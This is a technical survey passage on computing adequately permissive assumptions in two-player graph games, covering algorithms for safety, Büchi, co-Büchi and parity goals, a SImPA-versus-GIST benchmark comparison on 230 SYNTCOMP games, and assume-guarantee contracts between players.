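These goals need only three kinds of condition. Anand and colleagues introduce them with three small games, on which the following games are modelled.

Suppose Player 1 owns p, where it may wait or move the token to q, and the token can never leave q. Player 0 wants the token to eventually stay at p forever, ◇□{p}. If Player 1 moves to q even once, the goal becomes impossible. The assumption must therefore forbid the edge altogether,

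□¬(p, q),

and we call the edge *unsafe*.

Now suppose that the only edge from q leads back to p. Player 1 can move to q a hundred times and still satisfy the goal by waiting at p from then on. An assumption that forbade the edge would exclude these winning plays, so it should only require Player 1 to stop using the edge at some point,

◇□¬(p, q).

We then call the edge *co-live*.

For the last kind of condition, suppose Player 0 owns p and can move the token to q or r. Player 1 owns both q and r. From either of them it can return the token to p or move it to the other. Player 0 wants the token to visit p infinitely often, □◇{p}. This goal fails only if the token eventually goes back and forth between q and r forever. To rule this out, we assume that if the token is at q or r infinitely often, Player 1 returns it to p infinitely often, from either vertex:

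□◇{q, r} ⇒ □◇((q, p) ∨ (r, p)).

The two edges form a *live group*, and q and r are its sources. The condition does not require Player 1 to use both edges, so even if the token keeps visiting q and r, Player 1 may always return it from r.

An assumption may contain many edges and groups of each kind. We write src(H) for the set of sources of a live group H, and □◇H for the condition that the play takes some edge of H infinitely often.

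| Template | Formula | What Player 1 must do |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe edges S | □¬e for every e in S | never take an edge of S |
| co-live edges D | ◇□¬e for every e in D | take each edge of D only finitely often |
| live groups H₁, H₂, … | □◇src(Hᵢ) ⇒ □◇Hᵢ for every i | take some edge of Hᵢ infinitely often if the token visits a source of Hᵢ infinitely often |

### Why Player 1 can keep these conditions

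Every edge in these templates starts at a vertex that Player 1 owns. Player 1 can satisfy the conditions by looking only at the token's current position, without knowing Player 0's goal or strategy. It avoids the unsafe and co-live edges, and when the token is at a source of a live group, it takes an edge of that group.

Player 0 can keep the token away from Player 1's vertices, but this does not break the assumption, just as it does not break the conditional assumption in the three-vertex game. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (Schmuck, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about assumptions that restrict only the environment's moves.

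This works only if the conditions leave Player 1 a suitable edge at every vertex where it moves. If every edge from a vertex were unsafe, Player 1 would break the assumption as soon as the token arrived there. If the only edge in a live group were also co-live, Player 1 could keep both conditions only if the token eventually stopped visiting that edge's source, which Player 0 might prevent. The algorithms below never produce such conflicts.

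Conditions on edges also let a player change its strategy without solving the game again. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, use the same templates to describe a player's own winning strategies. In one of their examples, Player 0 wants the token to visit c or d infinitely often. It owns a vertex a with edges to both, and these edges form a live group. If Player 0 has always moved from a to d and a fault then disables that edge, it can switch to the edge to c. A supplier whose component must satisfy an assumption with live groups can adapt in the same way.

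### Avoiding a region

For a safety goal □F, the algorithm needs only unsafe edges. It first computes the cooperative winning region W, the set of vertices from which the players can together keep the token in F forever. It starts with all vertices of F and repeatedly deletes those that have no edge to a remaining vertex. When there is nothing more to delete, every remaining vertex has an edge to another remaining vertex or to itself, so the players can stay in F forever by following these edges.

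The assumption forbids all of Player 1's edges that lead from W to a vertex outside W. It meets the three conditions for an APA:

- It is implementable because every vertex in W has an edge that stays in W. Player 1 can always take such an edge, and outside W the assumption does not restrict it.
- It is sufficient because Player 0 can also choose edges that stay in W. If Player 1 avoids the unsafe edges, neither player moves the token out of W, so it stays in F.
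- It is permissive because a play that satisfies □F never leaves W. From each vertex on such a play, the rest of the play is a way of staying in F forever, so the vertex belongs to W.

In the three-vertex game, suppose Player 0 wants to avoid v2. The players can stay in {v0, v1}, and Player 1 has no edge that leaves this set, so the algorithm returns the assumption "true". If we add an edge from v0 to v2, the new edge is unsafe, but Player 1 may still wait at v0 or move to v1 any number of times.

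The algorithms for Büchi and co-Büchi goals both begin like the live-edge method in the previous section. They compute the cooperative region W for their own goal and forbid Player 1's edges out of W, which excludes no winning play. They then delete all vertices outside W and the edges that lead to them. The goal is possible from every vertex of the remaining graph, but Player 1 may still be able to delay it forever.

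### Revisiting a region

For a Büchi goal □◇F, the algorithm has to make sure that the token can always return to F. It works backwards from F, using a growing set U of vertices from which Player 0 can bring the token to F under the conditions found so far. At first, U contains only the vertices of F in the remaining graph. The algorithm then repeats three steps until U contains every vertex:

1. Add every vertex from which Player 0 can force the token into U without help.
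2. Collect all edges that lead from outside U into U, and make them one live group.
3. Add the sources of this group to U.

In step 1, the algorithm finds Player 0's vertices with at least one edge into U and Player 1's vertices whose edges all lead into U. It adds these to U and repeats the search until it finds no more.

After step 1, every edge that enters U from outside belongs to Player 1. If a Player 0 vertex had such an edge, Player 0 could move the token into U, so the algorithm would already have added that vertex to U. Steps 2 and 3 therefore place conditions only on Player 1.

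The process ends with every vertex in U. The algorithm has kept only vertices from which the goal is possible, so any vertex still outside U has a path to F. This path must enter U, and the last vertex before it does has an edge into U, so step 1 or step 3 will add that vertex.

In the three-vertex game with the goal □◇{v2}, step 1 adds v1 to U because Player 0 can move from there to v2. The only edge into U is now (v0, v1), so it forms a live group by itself. The algorithm thus returns the familiar assumption □◇{v0} ⇒ □◇(v0, v1).

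Nayak gives a longer example with six vertices, which we call w0 to w5. Player 0 wants the token to visit w3 infinitely often. Player 1 owns w0, w2 and w4, and four of its edges matter:

- e1 leads from w0 towards the target.
- e2 leads from w2 to w3.
- e3 leads from w4 to w3.
- e4 leads from w4 to w5, from which the token can never reach w3.

Player 1 has other moves from w0, w2 and w4 that do not bring the token closer to w3. Player 0 owns w1 and can move from there to w2.

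The cooperative region contains every vertex except w5, so e4 is unsafe. The algorithm deletes w5 and starts with U = {w3}:

| Round | Vertices from which Player 0 can force a visit to U | New live group | Sources added | U after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none outside U | {e2, e3} | w2, w4 | w2, w3, w4 |
| 2 | w1 | {e1} | w0 | w0, w1, w2, w3, w4 |

The complete assumption is

□¬e4 ∧ (□◇{w2, w4} ⇒ □◇(e2 ∨ e3)) ∧ (□◇{w0} ⇒ □◇e1).

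Suppose Player 1 satisfies this assumption and Player 0 always moves from w1 to w2. If the token keeps returning to w0, Player 1 must keep taking e1, which brings the token to another vertex of U. If the token keeps returning to w2 or w4, Player 1 must keep moving it to w3 from at least one of them.

### Why the Büchi assumption is an APA

Player 1 can keep the assumption by always taking an edge of the live group when the token is at one of the group's sources. Each vertex becomes a source at most once, because step 3 then adds it to U. Player 1 therefore never has to divide its moves from one vertex between several groups, so a memoryless strategy is enough. The algorithm deletes the unsafe edges before it forms any groups, so the two kinds of condition do not conflict.

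To prove sufficiency, we rank each vertex by when the algorithm added it to U. The vertices of F have rank 0, and the rank goes up by one each time the algorithm adds a batch of vertices in step 1 or step 3. Player 0's strategy is to force the token to a lower rank from every vertex added in step 1, and to keep it in W from every vertex in F.

Suppose this strategy fails on some play that satisfies the assumption. The token then visits F only finitely often, so the lowest rank it visits infinitely often is greater than 0. If the algorithm added the vertices of this rank in step 1, Player 0 forces the token to a lower rank after every visit. If it added them in step 3, they are the sources of a live group. Player 1 must take an edge of the group infinitely often, and all the group's edges lead to lower ranks. In both cases the token visits some lower rank infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

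Permissiveness follows from how the algorithm forms the groups. A winning play that visits the sources of a live group infinitely often also visits F infinitely often. When the algorithm formed the group, these sources were outside U and F was inside, so the play must cross into U infinitely often. The group contains every edge that makes this crossing, so the play takes edges of the group infinitely often.

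### Why the order of the steps matters

Skipping step 1 and requiring Player 1 to make progress wherever it has an edge towards the target may demand help that Player 0 does not need. This happens in a version of the earlier example from Anand and colleagues, where Player 0 wants the token to visit t infinitely often. The only edge from t leads to b, where Player 1 can move the token back to t or to f. Player 0 owns f, whose only edge leads to t. Every play therefore visits t infinitely often, whichever edge Player 1 chooses.

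If we skipped step 1, we would make Player 1's edge from b to t a live group, which would exclude the winning play that repeats t, b, f forever. The argument for permissiveness fails because this play returns to U = {t} through Player 0's edge from f, which is not in the group. Adding Player 0's edges to the groups would repair the argument, but in other games Player 0 could then break the assumption by not taking those edges.

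Using step 1, the algorithm first adds f to U. Both of Player 1's edges from b now lead into U, so it adds b too. No vertices remain outside U, and the algorithm returns "true".

The assumption restricts Player 1 only at vertices from which Player 0 needs help to win. If Player 0 can win from a vertex without help, it can force a visit to F from there, so Step 1 adds the vertex in the first round, before the algorithm forms any live group. Therefore, no live group starts in the adversarial winning region. Player 1 also cannot leave this region by an unsafe edge, because Player 0 can still win after any move Player 1 makes there.

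### Why single live edges are not enough

The live edges of Chatterjee and colleagues are live groups with one edge each. They work well when one particular event must eventually happen. Schmuck and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that has begun its landing manoeuvre. If its own controller works properly, the manoeuvre will eventually succeed, and a live edge can represent this.

The previous section showed that live edges are too strict if Player 1 has several ways of helping. They are also too strict if the helpful edges start at different vertices. In the game with p, q and r, a live edge from q to p would exclude the winning play that repeats p, q, r forever, and one from r to p would exclude the play that repeats p, r, q.

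The same problem arises in a standard synthesis example, where an arbiter gives two clients access to a shared resource. The clients are Player 1, and the arbiter's goal is to infinitely often reach a state with no pending requests. The live-edge method finds an assumption with two live edges, but some winning plays take neither edge infinitely often. Nayak reports that every APA for this game needs live groups.

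Live groups do have a disadvantage if we want to solve further games under the same assumption. Schmuck and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether Player 0 can win when the assumption is given in advance. Even for the simple goal of reaching a region once, the answer depends on the template:

| Given assumption | Goal of reaching a region | Parity goal |
|---|---|---|
| none | polynomial time | quasi-polynomial time |
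| live edges | polynomial time | quasi-polynomial time |
| co-live edges | polynomial time | quasi-polynomial time |
| live groups with one source each | polynomial time | quasi-polynomial time |
| live groups in general | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Quasi-polynomial time is the 2017 bound for ordinary parity games, which was the best known when Schmuck and colleagues wrote.

Groups with several sources, like the one with q and r, are difficult. They arise easily when designers combine several components in one game graph, because a single live edge in one component then corresponds to many edges in the combined graph, one for each state of the other components. The original condition only requires Player 1 to take some of these edges infinitely often, so together they form a live group with many sources.

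This result does not make the Büchi algorithm slower, because the ranks already provide a winning strategy for the original goal, so the algorithm does not have to search for one under its live groups. The difficulty appears if Player 0 later has to pursue a different goal under the same live groups.

### Staying in a region

For a co-Büchi goal ◇□F, the algorithm uses co-live edges instead of live groups. Live groups, like the live edges in the previous section, can force Player 1 to take certain edges infinitely often but cannot stop it from taking others infinitely often.

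After forbidding the edges that leave the cooperative region, the algorithm uses the computation for safety goals again to find the set U₀ of vertices from which the players can together keep the token in F forever. U₀ may be smaller than F, because the token may have to leave F from some of its vertices. The algorithm then marks all of Player 1's edges from U₀ to vertices outside U₀ as co-live.

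It then works outwards, starting with U = U₀. In each round it finds all vertices outside U that have an edge into U. If Player 1 owns such a vertex, the algorithm marks the vertex's edges that do not lead into U as co-live. It then adds all the vertices it found to U, whoever owns them, and continues until U contains every vertex.

Nayak's example again has six vertices, w0 to w5, but with different edges. Player 0 wants the token to eventually stay in {w2, w3}. This is impossible from w5, so Player 1's edge e4 from w4 to w5 is unsafe. The players can keep the token in {w2, w3} forever, so U₀ = {w2, w3}. Player 1's edges e1 and e2 lead out of this set, so the algorithm marks them as co-live.

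In the next round, w1 and w4 have edges into U. Player 0 owns w1, so w1 joins U and no edge there becomes co-live. Player 1 owns w4 and could move the token along e3 to a vertex outside U, so e3 becomes co-live. Only w0 is left. Player 1 can move from w0 into U or stay at w0 by taking e0, so e0 becomes co-live too. The assumption is that Player 1 never takes e4 and takes each of e0, e1, e2 and e3 only finitely often.

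Player 1 can satisfy such an assumption because each of its vertices has an unconditional edge. This edge stays in U₀ if the vertex is in U₀, and otherwise leads into the set U as it stood when the algorithm added the vertex.

For sufficiency, let Player 0 keep the token in U₀ once it is there, and otherwise always move it to a vertex that the algorithm added in an earlier round. Player 1 eventually stops taking co-live edges. From then on, every move by either player from outside U₀ brings the token to a vertex added in an earlier round. The token therefore reaches U₀ within as many moves as there were rounds. Neither player moves it out again, so it stays in F forever.

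To prove permissiveness, take any play that eventually stays in F. From that point on, all its vertices are in U₀, because the players can stay in F from each of them by following the rest of the play. Every co-live edge ends outside U₀, so the play takes such edges only finitely often.

This argument holds whether or not Player 0 could have forced the token into U without help. In a co-Büchi game, every winning play eventually stays in U₀, so a limit on what happens infinitely often outside U₀ cannot exclude it. A winning play in a Büchi game may instead keep returning to the outer vertices forever, so an unnecessary condition there may exclude it.

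The algorithm may still mark more edges than necessary. In the game with t, b and f, suppose t's only outgoing edge is to itself and Player 0 wants the token to stay there. Every play reaches t within two moves, but the algorithm marks Player 1's edge from b to f as co-live because f is not yet in U. Anand and colleagues describe a variant that first adds the vertices from which Player 0 can force the token into U, as in the Büchi algorithm. This variant leaves the edge from b to f unmarked.

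Even necessary co-live edges may restrict Player 1 more than another APA would. If Player 0 wants the token to eventually stay at v1 in the three-vertex game, the algorithm returns ◇□¬(v0, v0), which lets Player 1 wait at v0 only finitely often. The assumption □◇{v0} ⇒ □◇(v0, v1), shown earlier to be an APA for the same goal, is weaker because it lets Player 1 wait once on every visit to v0 for as long as Player 0 keeps leaving v1.

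### Running time

All three algorithms take time proportional to m + n on a graph with n vertices and m edges. Each vertex joins U only once, and the algorithm can keep a count of how many of each vertex's edges lead into U. It updates these counts only when a vertex joins U, so it handles each edge a fixed number of times.

Anand and colleagues also give versions that operate on sets of vertices instead of single vertices. These are closer to the textbook algorithms for such games but have higher time bounds of n² for safety goals and n³ for Büchi and co-Büchi goals.

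With the linear-time versions, computing the help that Player 0 needs in a Büchi or co-Büchi game takes less time than finding where it can win alone, which takes time proportional to mn. On a graph with 10,000 vertices and 50,000 edges, m + n is 60,000, while mn is 500 million.

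## Computing assumptions for parity goals, and test results

The players can meet a Büchi goal only by revisiting the target forever, and a co-Büchi goal only by eventually staying in it. A parity goal may allow several ways to win. With priorities 0, 1 and 2, for example, the token may eventually stay at vertices of priority 0, or it may keep visiting priority 1 as long as it also keeps visiting priority 2. A permissive assumption has to allow both, and unsafe edges, co-live edges and live groups cannot always express such an assumption.

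### Conditional live groups

In one example game, the three vertices u0, u1 and u2 have priorities 0, 1 and 2. Player 1 owns u0, where it may leave the token in place or move it to u1 or u2. From u1 and u2, the token can only return to u0. Player 0 has no choices, so an assumption made of templates must allow every winning play and exclude every losing one. The losing plays are those that visit u1 infinitely often but u2 only finitely often.

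No edge can be unsafe or co-live, because for each edge some winning play takes it infinitely often. The assumption can therefore use only live groups. The play that waits at u0 forever wins, so every live group with u0 as a source must contain the waiting edge. But then the losing play that repeats u0, u0, u1 also satisfies every live group.

The solution is to require moves to u2 only if the token keeps visiting u1:

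□◇{u1} ⇒ (□◇{u0} ⇒ □◇(u0, u2)).

Nayak calls such a condition a *conditional live group*. It consists of a set of vertices R and a collection of live groups H₁, H₂, and so on. If the token visits R infinitely often, Player 1 must respect all of these live groups:

□◇R ⇒ (□◇src(Hᵢ) ⇒ □◇Hᵢ for every i).

An ordinary live group is the special case in which R contains every vertex. In the parity algorithm, R always consists of vertices with the same odd priority, and the live groups lead the token to higher even priorities.

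### From the highest priority down

As with Büchi and co-Büchi goals, the algorithm first computes the cooperative winning region W, marks Player 1's edges out of W as unsafe, and deletes everything outside W. It then repeatedly examines the highest priority d in the remaining graph.

If d is odd, a winning play can visit priority d only finitely often. The algorithm finds the vertices from which the players can together win without visiting priority d at all. It moves all other vertices from the graph to a set C, which the token should visit only finitely often.

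If d is even, one way to win is to visit priority d infinitely often. The algorithm finds the region W_d of vertices from which the players can do this together. It then creates a conditional live group for each odd priority i below d. Its set R contains the vertices of priority i in W_d, and its live groups come from running the Büchi algorithm inside W_d, with all vertices with even priorities from i + 1 to d as the target. The algorithm then removes W_d from the graph. Some vertices of priority d may remain, but the token can visit each of them at most once without leaving the remaining graph, so the algorithm changes their priority to 0.

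When the graph is empty, the algorithm computes the co-live edges by running the co-Büchi algorithm once on all of W, with the goal of eventually staying out of C. The 2023 version by Anand and colleagues instead computes co-live edges each time it reaches an odd priority.

For Büchi and co-Büchi goals, this procedure gives the same assumptions as the algorithms in the previous section. A co-Büchi goal has only priorities 0 and 1, so no odd priority is below an even one and the algorithm creates no conditional live groups. A Büchi goal has priorities 1 and 2. All sources of its live groups have priority 1, so the condition on R is redundant and the live groups are ordinary ones.

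### An example with seven vertices

Nayak's example has seven vertices, which we call w1 to w7. The first five have priorities 1 to 5 in order, w6 has priority 4 and w7 has priority 3. Player 1 owns w1, w2, w5 and w6. The edges that matter are these:

- From w1, Player 1 can move the token to w2, and from w2 it can move it to w4. It also has other moves from both vertices that delay this progress.
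- From w5, Player 1 can stay where it is or return the token to the rest of the graph.
- From w6, Player 1 can move the token to w5, to w7 or elsewhere.

The players cannot win from w7, even together, so the edge from w6 to w7 is unsafe. After deleting w7, the algorithm needs two rounds:

| Highest priority | What the algorithm finds | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | the players can win without priority 5 from w1, w2, w3, w4 and w6 | w5 goes into C |
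| 4 | the players can visit priority 4 infinitely often from all five remaining vertices | conditional live groups for priorities 1 and 3 |

For priority 1, the target consists of the vertices with priority 2 or 4. Player 0 needs help only at w1, so the conditional live group has R = {w1} and one live group, which contains the edge from w1 to w2. For priority 3, the target consists only of the vertices with priority 4. The conditional live group has R = {w3} and two live groups, one with the edge from w2 to w4 and one with the edge from w1 to w2.

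Finally, the algorithm has to keep the token from visiting w5 infinitely often, so it marks the edge from w6 to w5 and the self-loop on w5 as co-live.

We can simplify the result a little. The edge from w1 to w2 appears in both conditional live groups, but for priority 1 the condition is that the token keeps visiting w1, which is also the edge's source. Player 1 must therefore respect this live group whether or not the token keeps visiting w3. The whole assumption is

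□¬(w6, w7) ∧ ◇□¬(w6, w5) ∧ ◇□¬(w5, w5) ∧ (□◇{w1} ⇒ □◇(w1, w2)) ∧ (□◇{w3} ⇒ (□◇{w2} ⇒ □◇(w2, w4))).

Only the last part needs a separate condition. If the token visits w3 only finitely often, Player 1 never has to move it from w2 to w4, because priority 2 is enough to beat priority 1.

### Why the result is an APA

Every vertex of W ends up either in C or in exactly one of the regions W_d.

The assumption is **implementable**. Unsafe edges end outside W, co-live edges end in C, and the edges of live groups end in some W_d, so no live group requires an edge that the other conditions forbid. Player 1 also always has an edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live. One vertex may be a source of several live groups, so Player 1 may have to take one edge from it for priority 1 and another for priority 3. It can take them in turn, but may need memory to do so, unlike in a Büchi game.

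To show that the assumption is sufficient, let Player 0 follow the co-Büchi strategy until the token stops visiting C. From then on, the token can move from one region W_d to another only if the algorithm removed the new region later, because any remaining vertex with an edge into an earlier region would have belonged to that region. The token therefore eventually stays in one region W_d.

Inside this region, Player 0 has one Büchi strategy for each odd priority below d. At each of its vertices, it cycles through these strategies, switching to the next one each time the token returns. If the token visits an odd priority i infinitely often, Player 1 must respect the live groups for i, and Player 0 uses its strategy for i infinitely often at each of its vertices that the token visits infinitely often. The ranking argument for Büchi goals therefore still applies, and the token keeps reaching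 even priorities above i. The highest priority visited infinitely often is then even, so Player 0 wins.

**The assumption is permissive.** A winning play never leaves W, so it takes no unsafe edge. Let j be the highest priority among the vertices that the play visits infinitely often, which is even. The algorithm cannot move any of these vertices to C while processing an odd priority above j, because the players could keep visiting these same vertices and win without that priority. Each of these vertices can be reached from the others, so the algorithm has put them all into a single region W_d by the time it has processed j. The play therefore visits C only finitely often and takes each co-live edge only finitely often. If the play also visits an odd priority i infinitely often, then j > i, so it keeps reaching the target of the live groups for i. By the permissiveness proof for Büchi goals,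 it respects those groups.

### Running time

On a graph with n vertices and m edges, the algorithm goes through at most about n priorities. For each one, it runs the Büchi algorithm at most about n times, and each run takes time proportional to m + n. The total time is at most proportional to n²(m + n). Since m is at most n², Nayak gives the bound as O(n⁴).

This bound allows for almost as many priorities as vertices. With only d priorities, the same count gives d²(m + n), which is linear in the size of the graph when d is fixed.

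### SImPA and GIST on 230 games

Anand and colleagues implemented their algorithms in a prototype called SImPA, short for "sufficient, implementable and permissive assumptions". They compared it with GIST, the tool that looks for small sets of unsafe and live edges. GIST was no longer available, even from its developers, so Anand and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description.

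Anand and colleagues also changed GIST's stopping rule. The original keeps removing live edges while Player 0 can still win from one chosen starting vertex. In the tests, GIST stopped as soon as Player 0 could no longer win from at least one vertex of the cooperative region. Under this rule, GIST had to find an assumption for the whole region, as SImPA does. They argue that the change favours GIST because it stops earlier.

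The 230 parity games came from the benchmarks of SYNTCOMP, the reactive synthesis competition. Each tool had one hour per game on a desktop computer.

| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
| Mean time without timeouts | 64.8 s | 209.2 s |
| Timeouts | 0 | 59 (26%) |
| Games with no assumption found | 0 | 20 (9%) |

The mean of 1,079 seconds counts each timeout as exactly one hour, so GIST's true mean would be higher. SImPA's mean is not typical either. It took less than a tenth of a second on more than half of the games, and the two slowest games account for over a third of its total time. A few games from the full results show the range:

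| Game | Vertices | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment | 12 | 0.003 s | 0.002 s |
| full arbiter 3 | 1,403 | 0.08 s | 539 s |
| amba decomposed lock 3 | 1,558 | 0.07 s | 3,000 s |
| simple arbiter unreal3 | 45,260 | 201 s | 3,203 s |
| amba decomposed encode 14 | 1,245,861 | 2,960 s | timeout |

Anand and colleagues report in their summary that SImPA was faster than GIST on all 230 games. Their full results include a few exceptions that make no practical difference: the tools tied on a few of the smallest games, and GIST was a thousandth of a second faster on Increment.

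GIST computed no assumption for 20 games, all with four or five priorities. This is a limitation of its method, not its speed, because some parity games, like some co-Büchi games, have no sufficient set of live edges.

The difference in speed is harder to interpret, because GIST is designed to find a small assumption, whereas SImPA does not minimise anything. The tests therefore mainly measure how much time giving up minimality saves. Anand and colleagues also report that whenever GIST's assumption was an APA, SImPA found the same one much faster, but they do not say how often this happened.

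All but about fifteen of the games have three or four priorities, so we can learn little from the tests about games with many priorities, where the n⁴ bound matters most. The tests do show how running time grows with graph size. In the "amba decomposed encode" family, each of the largest games is roughly twice the size of the one before, and SImPA takes about four times as long to process it. This growth is far below the factor of sixteen that the n⁴ bound would allow, but above the factor of two that we would expect with a fixed number of priorities.

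### The two-client arbiter

The arbiter from the previous section illustrates the computed assumptions. *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) describes its protocol. A client turns on its request signal, and the arbiter responds by turning on that client's grant signal. When the client finishes with the resource, it turns off its request signal, and the arbiter then turns off the grant signal. The arbiter must never grant both clients at once, and each client's request and grant signals must agree infinitely often.

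The arbiter cannot guarantee this. If one client keeps the resource forever, the other waits forever. The usual remedy is an assumption written by hand. Let rᵢ be the request of client i, gᵢ its grant, and ○rᵢ the value of rᵢ at the next step. For each client, the assumption is

¬rᵢ ∧ □((rᵢ ≠ gᵢ) ⇒ (rᵢ = ○rᵢ)) ∧ □((rᵢ ∧ gᵢ) ⇒ ◇¬rᵢ).

In words, the client starts without a request, does not change its request signal until the arbiter responds to it, and eventually releases the resource after getting it.

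SImPA received the game without this assumption. The game's vertices record the request and grant signals and whether any request is pending, and the Büchi goal is to visit vertices with no pending requests infinitely often. Every vertex is in the cooperative region, so there are no unsafe edges. SImPA found two live groups in 0.01 seconds, according to the published version by Anand and colleagues. GIST took 6.44 seconds to find its live edges, which are not permissive.

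If client 2 repeatedly has the resource while client 1 is waiting for it, one of the live groups in SImPA's assumption requires client 2 to release the resource at some point while client 1 is still requesting it. The handwritten assumption includes a similar duty to release. But the live groups do not rule out any single move, so client 1 may also withdraw its request and make it again later, even infinitely often, as long as the required moves keep happening too. The handwritten assumption forbids client 1 from withdrawing its request even once while it is waiting.

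The handwritten assumption is the stricter of the two because of what it requires of client 1, but it is less strict than Nayak says. Nayak says it leaves the clients only one move in this situation, in which client 2 releases the resource at once and client 1 keeps asking. The formula only requires client 2 to release the resource *eventually*, so client 2 may keep it for a while.

### What the tests leave out

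The tests measure how quickly SImPA computes assumptions, but not whether people can read them. The handwritten assumption for the arbiter consists of three short conditions per client, which an engineer can check against a client's design without seeing the game graph. SImPA's live groups are sets of edges in that graph. Anand and colleagues explain one with a diagram of part of the graph, which would be hard to do for a graph with a million vertices. Saarland University's *RESY* (2007), a tool that computes assumptions for verifying programs with several processes, minimises them because small assumptions are useful as documentation.

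The tests also do not show whether the computed assumptions contain more conditions than Player 0 needs. The parity algorithm uses the co-Büchi algorithm as a subroutine, which sometimes marks unnecessary edges as co-live. This could matter because, according to *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability*, controllers built under unnecessary assumptions are correct but inflexible and fragile, since they meet their guarantees only in very specific environments. A permissive assumption can still contain unnecessary conditions, because those conditions may exclude only losing plays.

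Of the steps the tests leave out, building the game graph takes the most computation. Both tools start from a finished parity game, but a designer usually starts from a formula. Pnueli attributes the doubly exponential complexity of LTL synthesis to translating the formula into a game. The first exponential comes from turning the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the second from making that automaton deterministic, so a polynomial algorithm that runs on the finished graph cannot remove either.

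The game graphs can grow quickly. In the "full arbiter" benchmark family, games 2 to 5 have 204, 1,403, 7,444 and 44,019 vertices, and SImPA's time rises from 0.007 to 109 seconds. By comparison, the handwritten assumption needs only three more conditions for each added client.

Designers can avoid part of this computation by using GR(1), as in the original arbiter example. The user then supplies the specification as a set of small deterministic automata, so neither translation is needed (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011, *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*). Combining the automata can still produce an exponentially large graph.

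## Contracts in which each player's assumption is another player's duty

The algorithms in the last two sections compute what one player needs from another, but they don't make the other player provide it. If both players have their own goals, each has to take on the other's assumption as a duty.

In their work on contracts, Anand and colleagues describe a pen factory with two robots. One robot carries raw material from a store to a machine, so it must visit both places infinitely often. The other robot uses the same store, and if it parks there for good, the first robot can never collect anything. The first robot can assume that the second will always leave the store eventually, but this helps only if the second robot's controller makes it leave while pursuing its own goal.

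### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract between Player 0 and Player 1 gives each player an assumption about the other and a guarantee about its own behaviour. We write Ψ_p for what the other player assumes about Player p, and G_p for what Player p guarantees. Every play that satisfies G_p must also satisfy Ψ_p, so a player who keeps its guarantee behaves as the other player assumes. The simplest choice is G_p = Ψ_p, which we use from here on. Ψ_p is then both Player p's duty and the other player's assumption.

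We still have to say what each controller must achieve. The usual answer is that a player owes its duty and its goal only if the other player does its own duty:

- Player 0 must satisfy Ψ_1 ⇒ (Ψ_0 ∧ Φ_0).
- Player 1 must satisfy Ψ_0 ⇒ (Ψ_1 ∧ Φ_1).

Each player promises exactly what the other needs, but each promise depends on the other, and nothing ensures that either player starts keeping its promise.

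### Two players who wait for each other

Filippidis and Murray (2015), in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, use two players, Alice and Bob, to illustrate the problem. Alice promises that whenever Bob acts, she will act later, and Bob promises to do the same whenever Alice acts. If neither ever acts, both have kept their promises. A single unprompted action by either would start an endless exchange.

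We can turn this into a game in which the players take turns and may act or pass on each turn. Let a mean that Player 0 acts and b that Player 1 acts. Each player wants the other to act at least once, so Φ_0 = ◇b and Φ_1 = ◇a. Each player also assumes that the other will do so, which gives Ψ_1 = ◇b and Ψ_0 = ◇a. Under the usual contract, Player 0 must satisfy

◇b ⇒ (◇a ∧ ◇b),

and Player 1 must satisfy the same formula with a and b exchanged. Each player can win its game by passing until the other has acted and then acting too. But if both use this strategy, nobody ever acts. Both assumptions fail, so both implications hold, and neither player reaches its goal.

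The three conditions on assumptions do not prevent this. The formula ◇b is an adequately permissive assumption (APA) for Player 0's goal. It is sufficient and permissive because it is the same formula as the goal, and it is implementable because Player 1 can act on any turn. Likewise, ◇a is an APA for Player 1's goal. Implementability stops a player from *forcing* the other to break an assumption, but here each player chooses not to act and still satisfies the contract because the other has not acted either.

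### Why the circle is harmless for safety promises

In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) compare two contracts between the same two programs. One program repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0.

Suppose each of two programs guarantees that its own variable will always be 0 if the other variable always is. Both programs meet this guarantee, and both variables stay at 0. Now suppose each program guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1 if the other variable eventually is. The programs meet this guarantee too, since each would copy a 1 if one appeared, but both variables stay at 0 forever.

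The two cases differ because a program can break "always 0" only at a definite moment. The first program to change its variable would do so while the other was still meeting its guarantee, so it would violate its contract. Breaking "eventually 1", which Abadi and Lamport call a sin of omission, happens at no particular moment, so neither program is the first to break its guarantee.

*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes this argument exact by strengthening the guarantee "if E, then M" to also require that if E holds for the first n states, M holds for the first n + 1. Suppose each of two programs gives this guarantee, and each program's E is the other's M. For n = 0 there is nothing to assume, so both properties hold in the first state. If both hold for the first n states, both must also hold in the next. By induction, both hold on every finite history, and if they are safety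 properties, they therefore hold forever.

The induction also works for "eventually 1", but it proves nothing useful. No finite history violates that property, because a 1 may always come later.

The plain implication is weaker than the strengthened promise because it also allows a program to break its promise first, as long as the other program later breaks its own. According to Abadi and Lamport, this does not change which programs can meet the specification. A program could use the extra freedom only by predicting that its environment will break the assumption.

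A similar argument works on game graphs if the assumptions consist only of unsafe edges and are implementable. Suppose Player 0 follows a strategy that wins under the usual contract, but is the first to take an unsafe edge. Player 1 could then fulfill its own duty for the rest of the play, and Player 0 would lose, which contradicts the strategy being winning. For the same reason, Player 1 cannot be the first, and the two players never move at once. So neither player takes an unsafe edge, both assumptions hold, and both players achieve their goals. The goals may be of any kind.

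### What safety contracts leave out

Many players need help that a safety assumption cannot describe well. In the three-vertex game, Player 0 needs Player 1 to keep moving the token on from v0. Every finite history in this game can continue as a winning play, so a safety assumption that allows all winning plays must allow every play. That assumption is "true", which is not sufficient. A stronger safety assumption could set a deadline, such as "Player 1 never waits at v0 more than ten times in a row". This would help Player 0 but exclude winning plays with longer waits.

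A safety contract could instead prescribe a single winning play move by move, so in principle safety contracts can solve any game that the players can win together from a given vertex. But someone would have to know every player's goal to compute this play, and the contract would leave the players no choice of moves.

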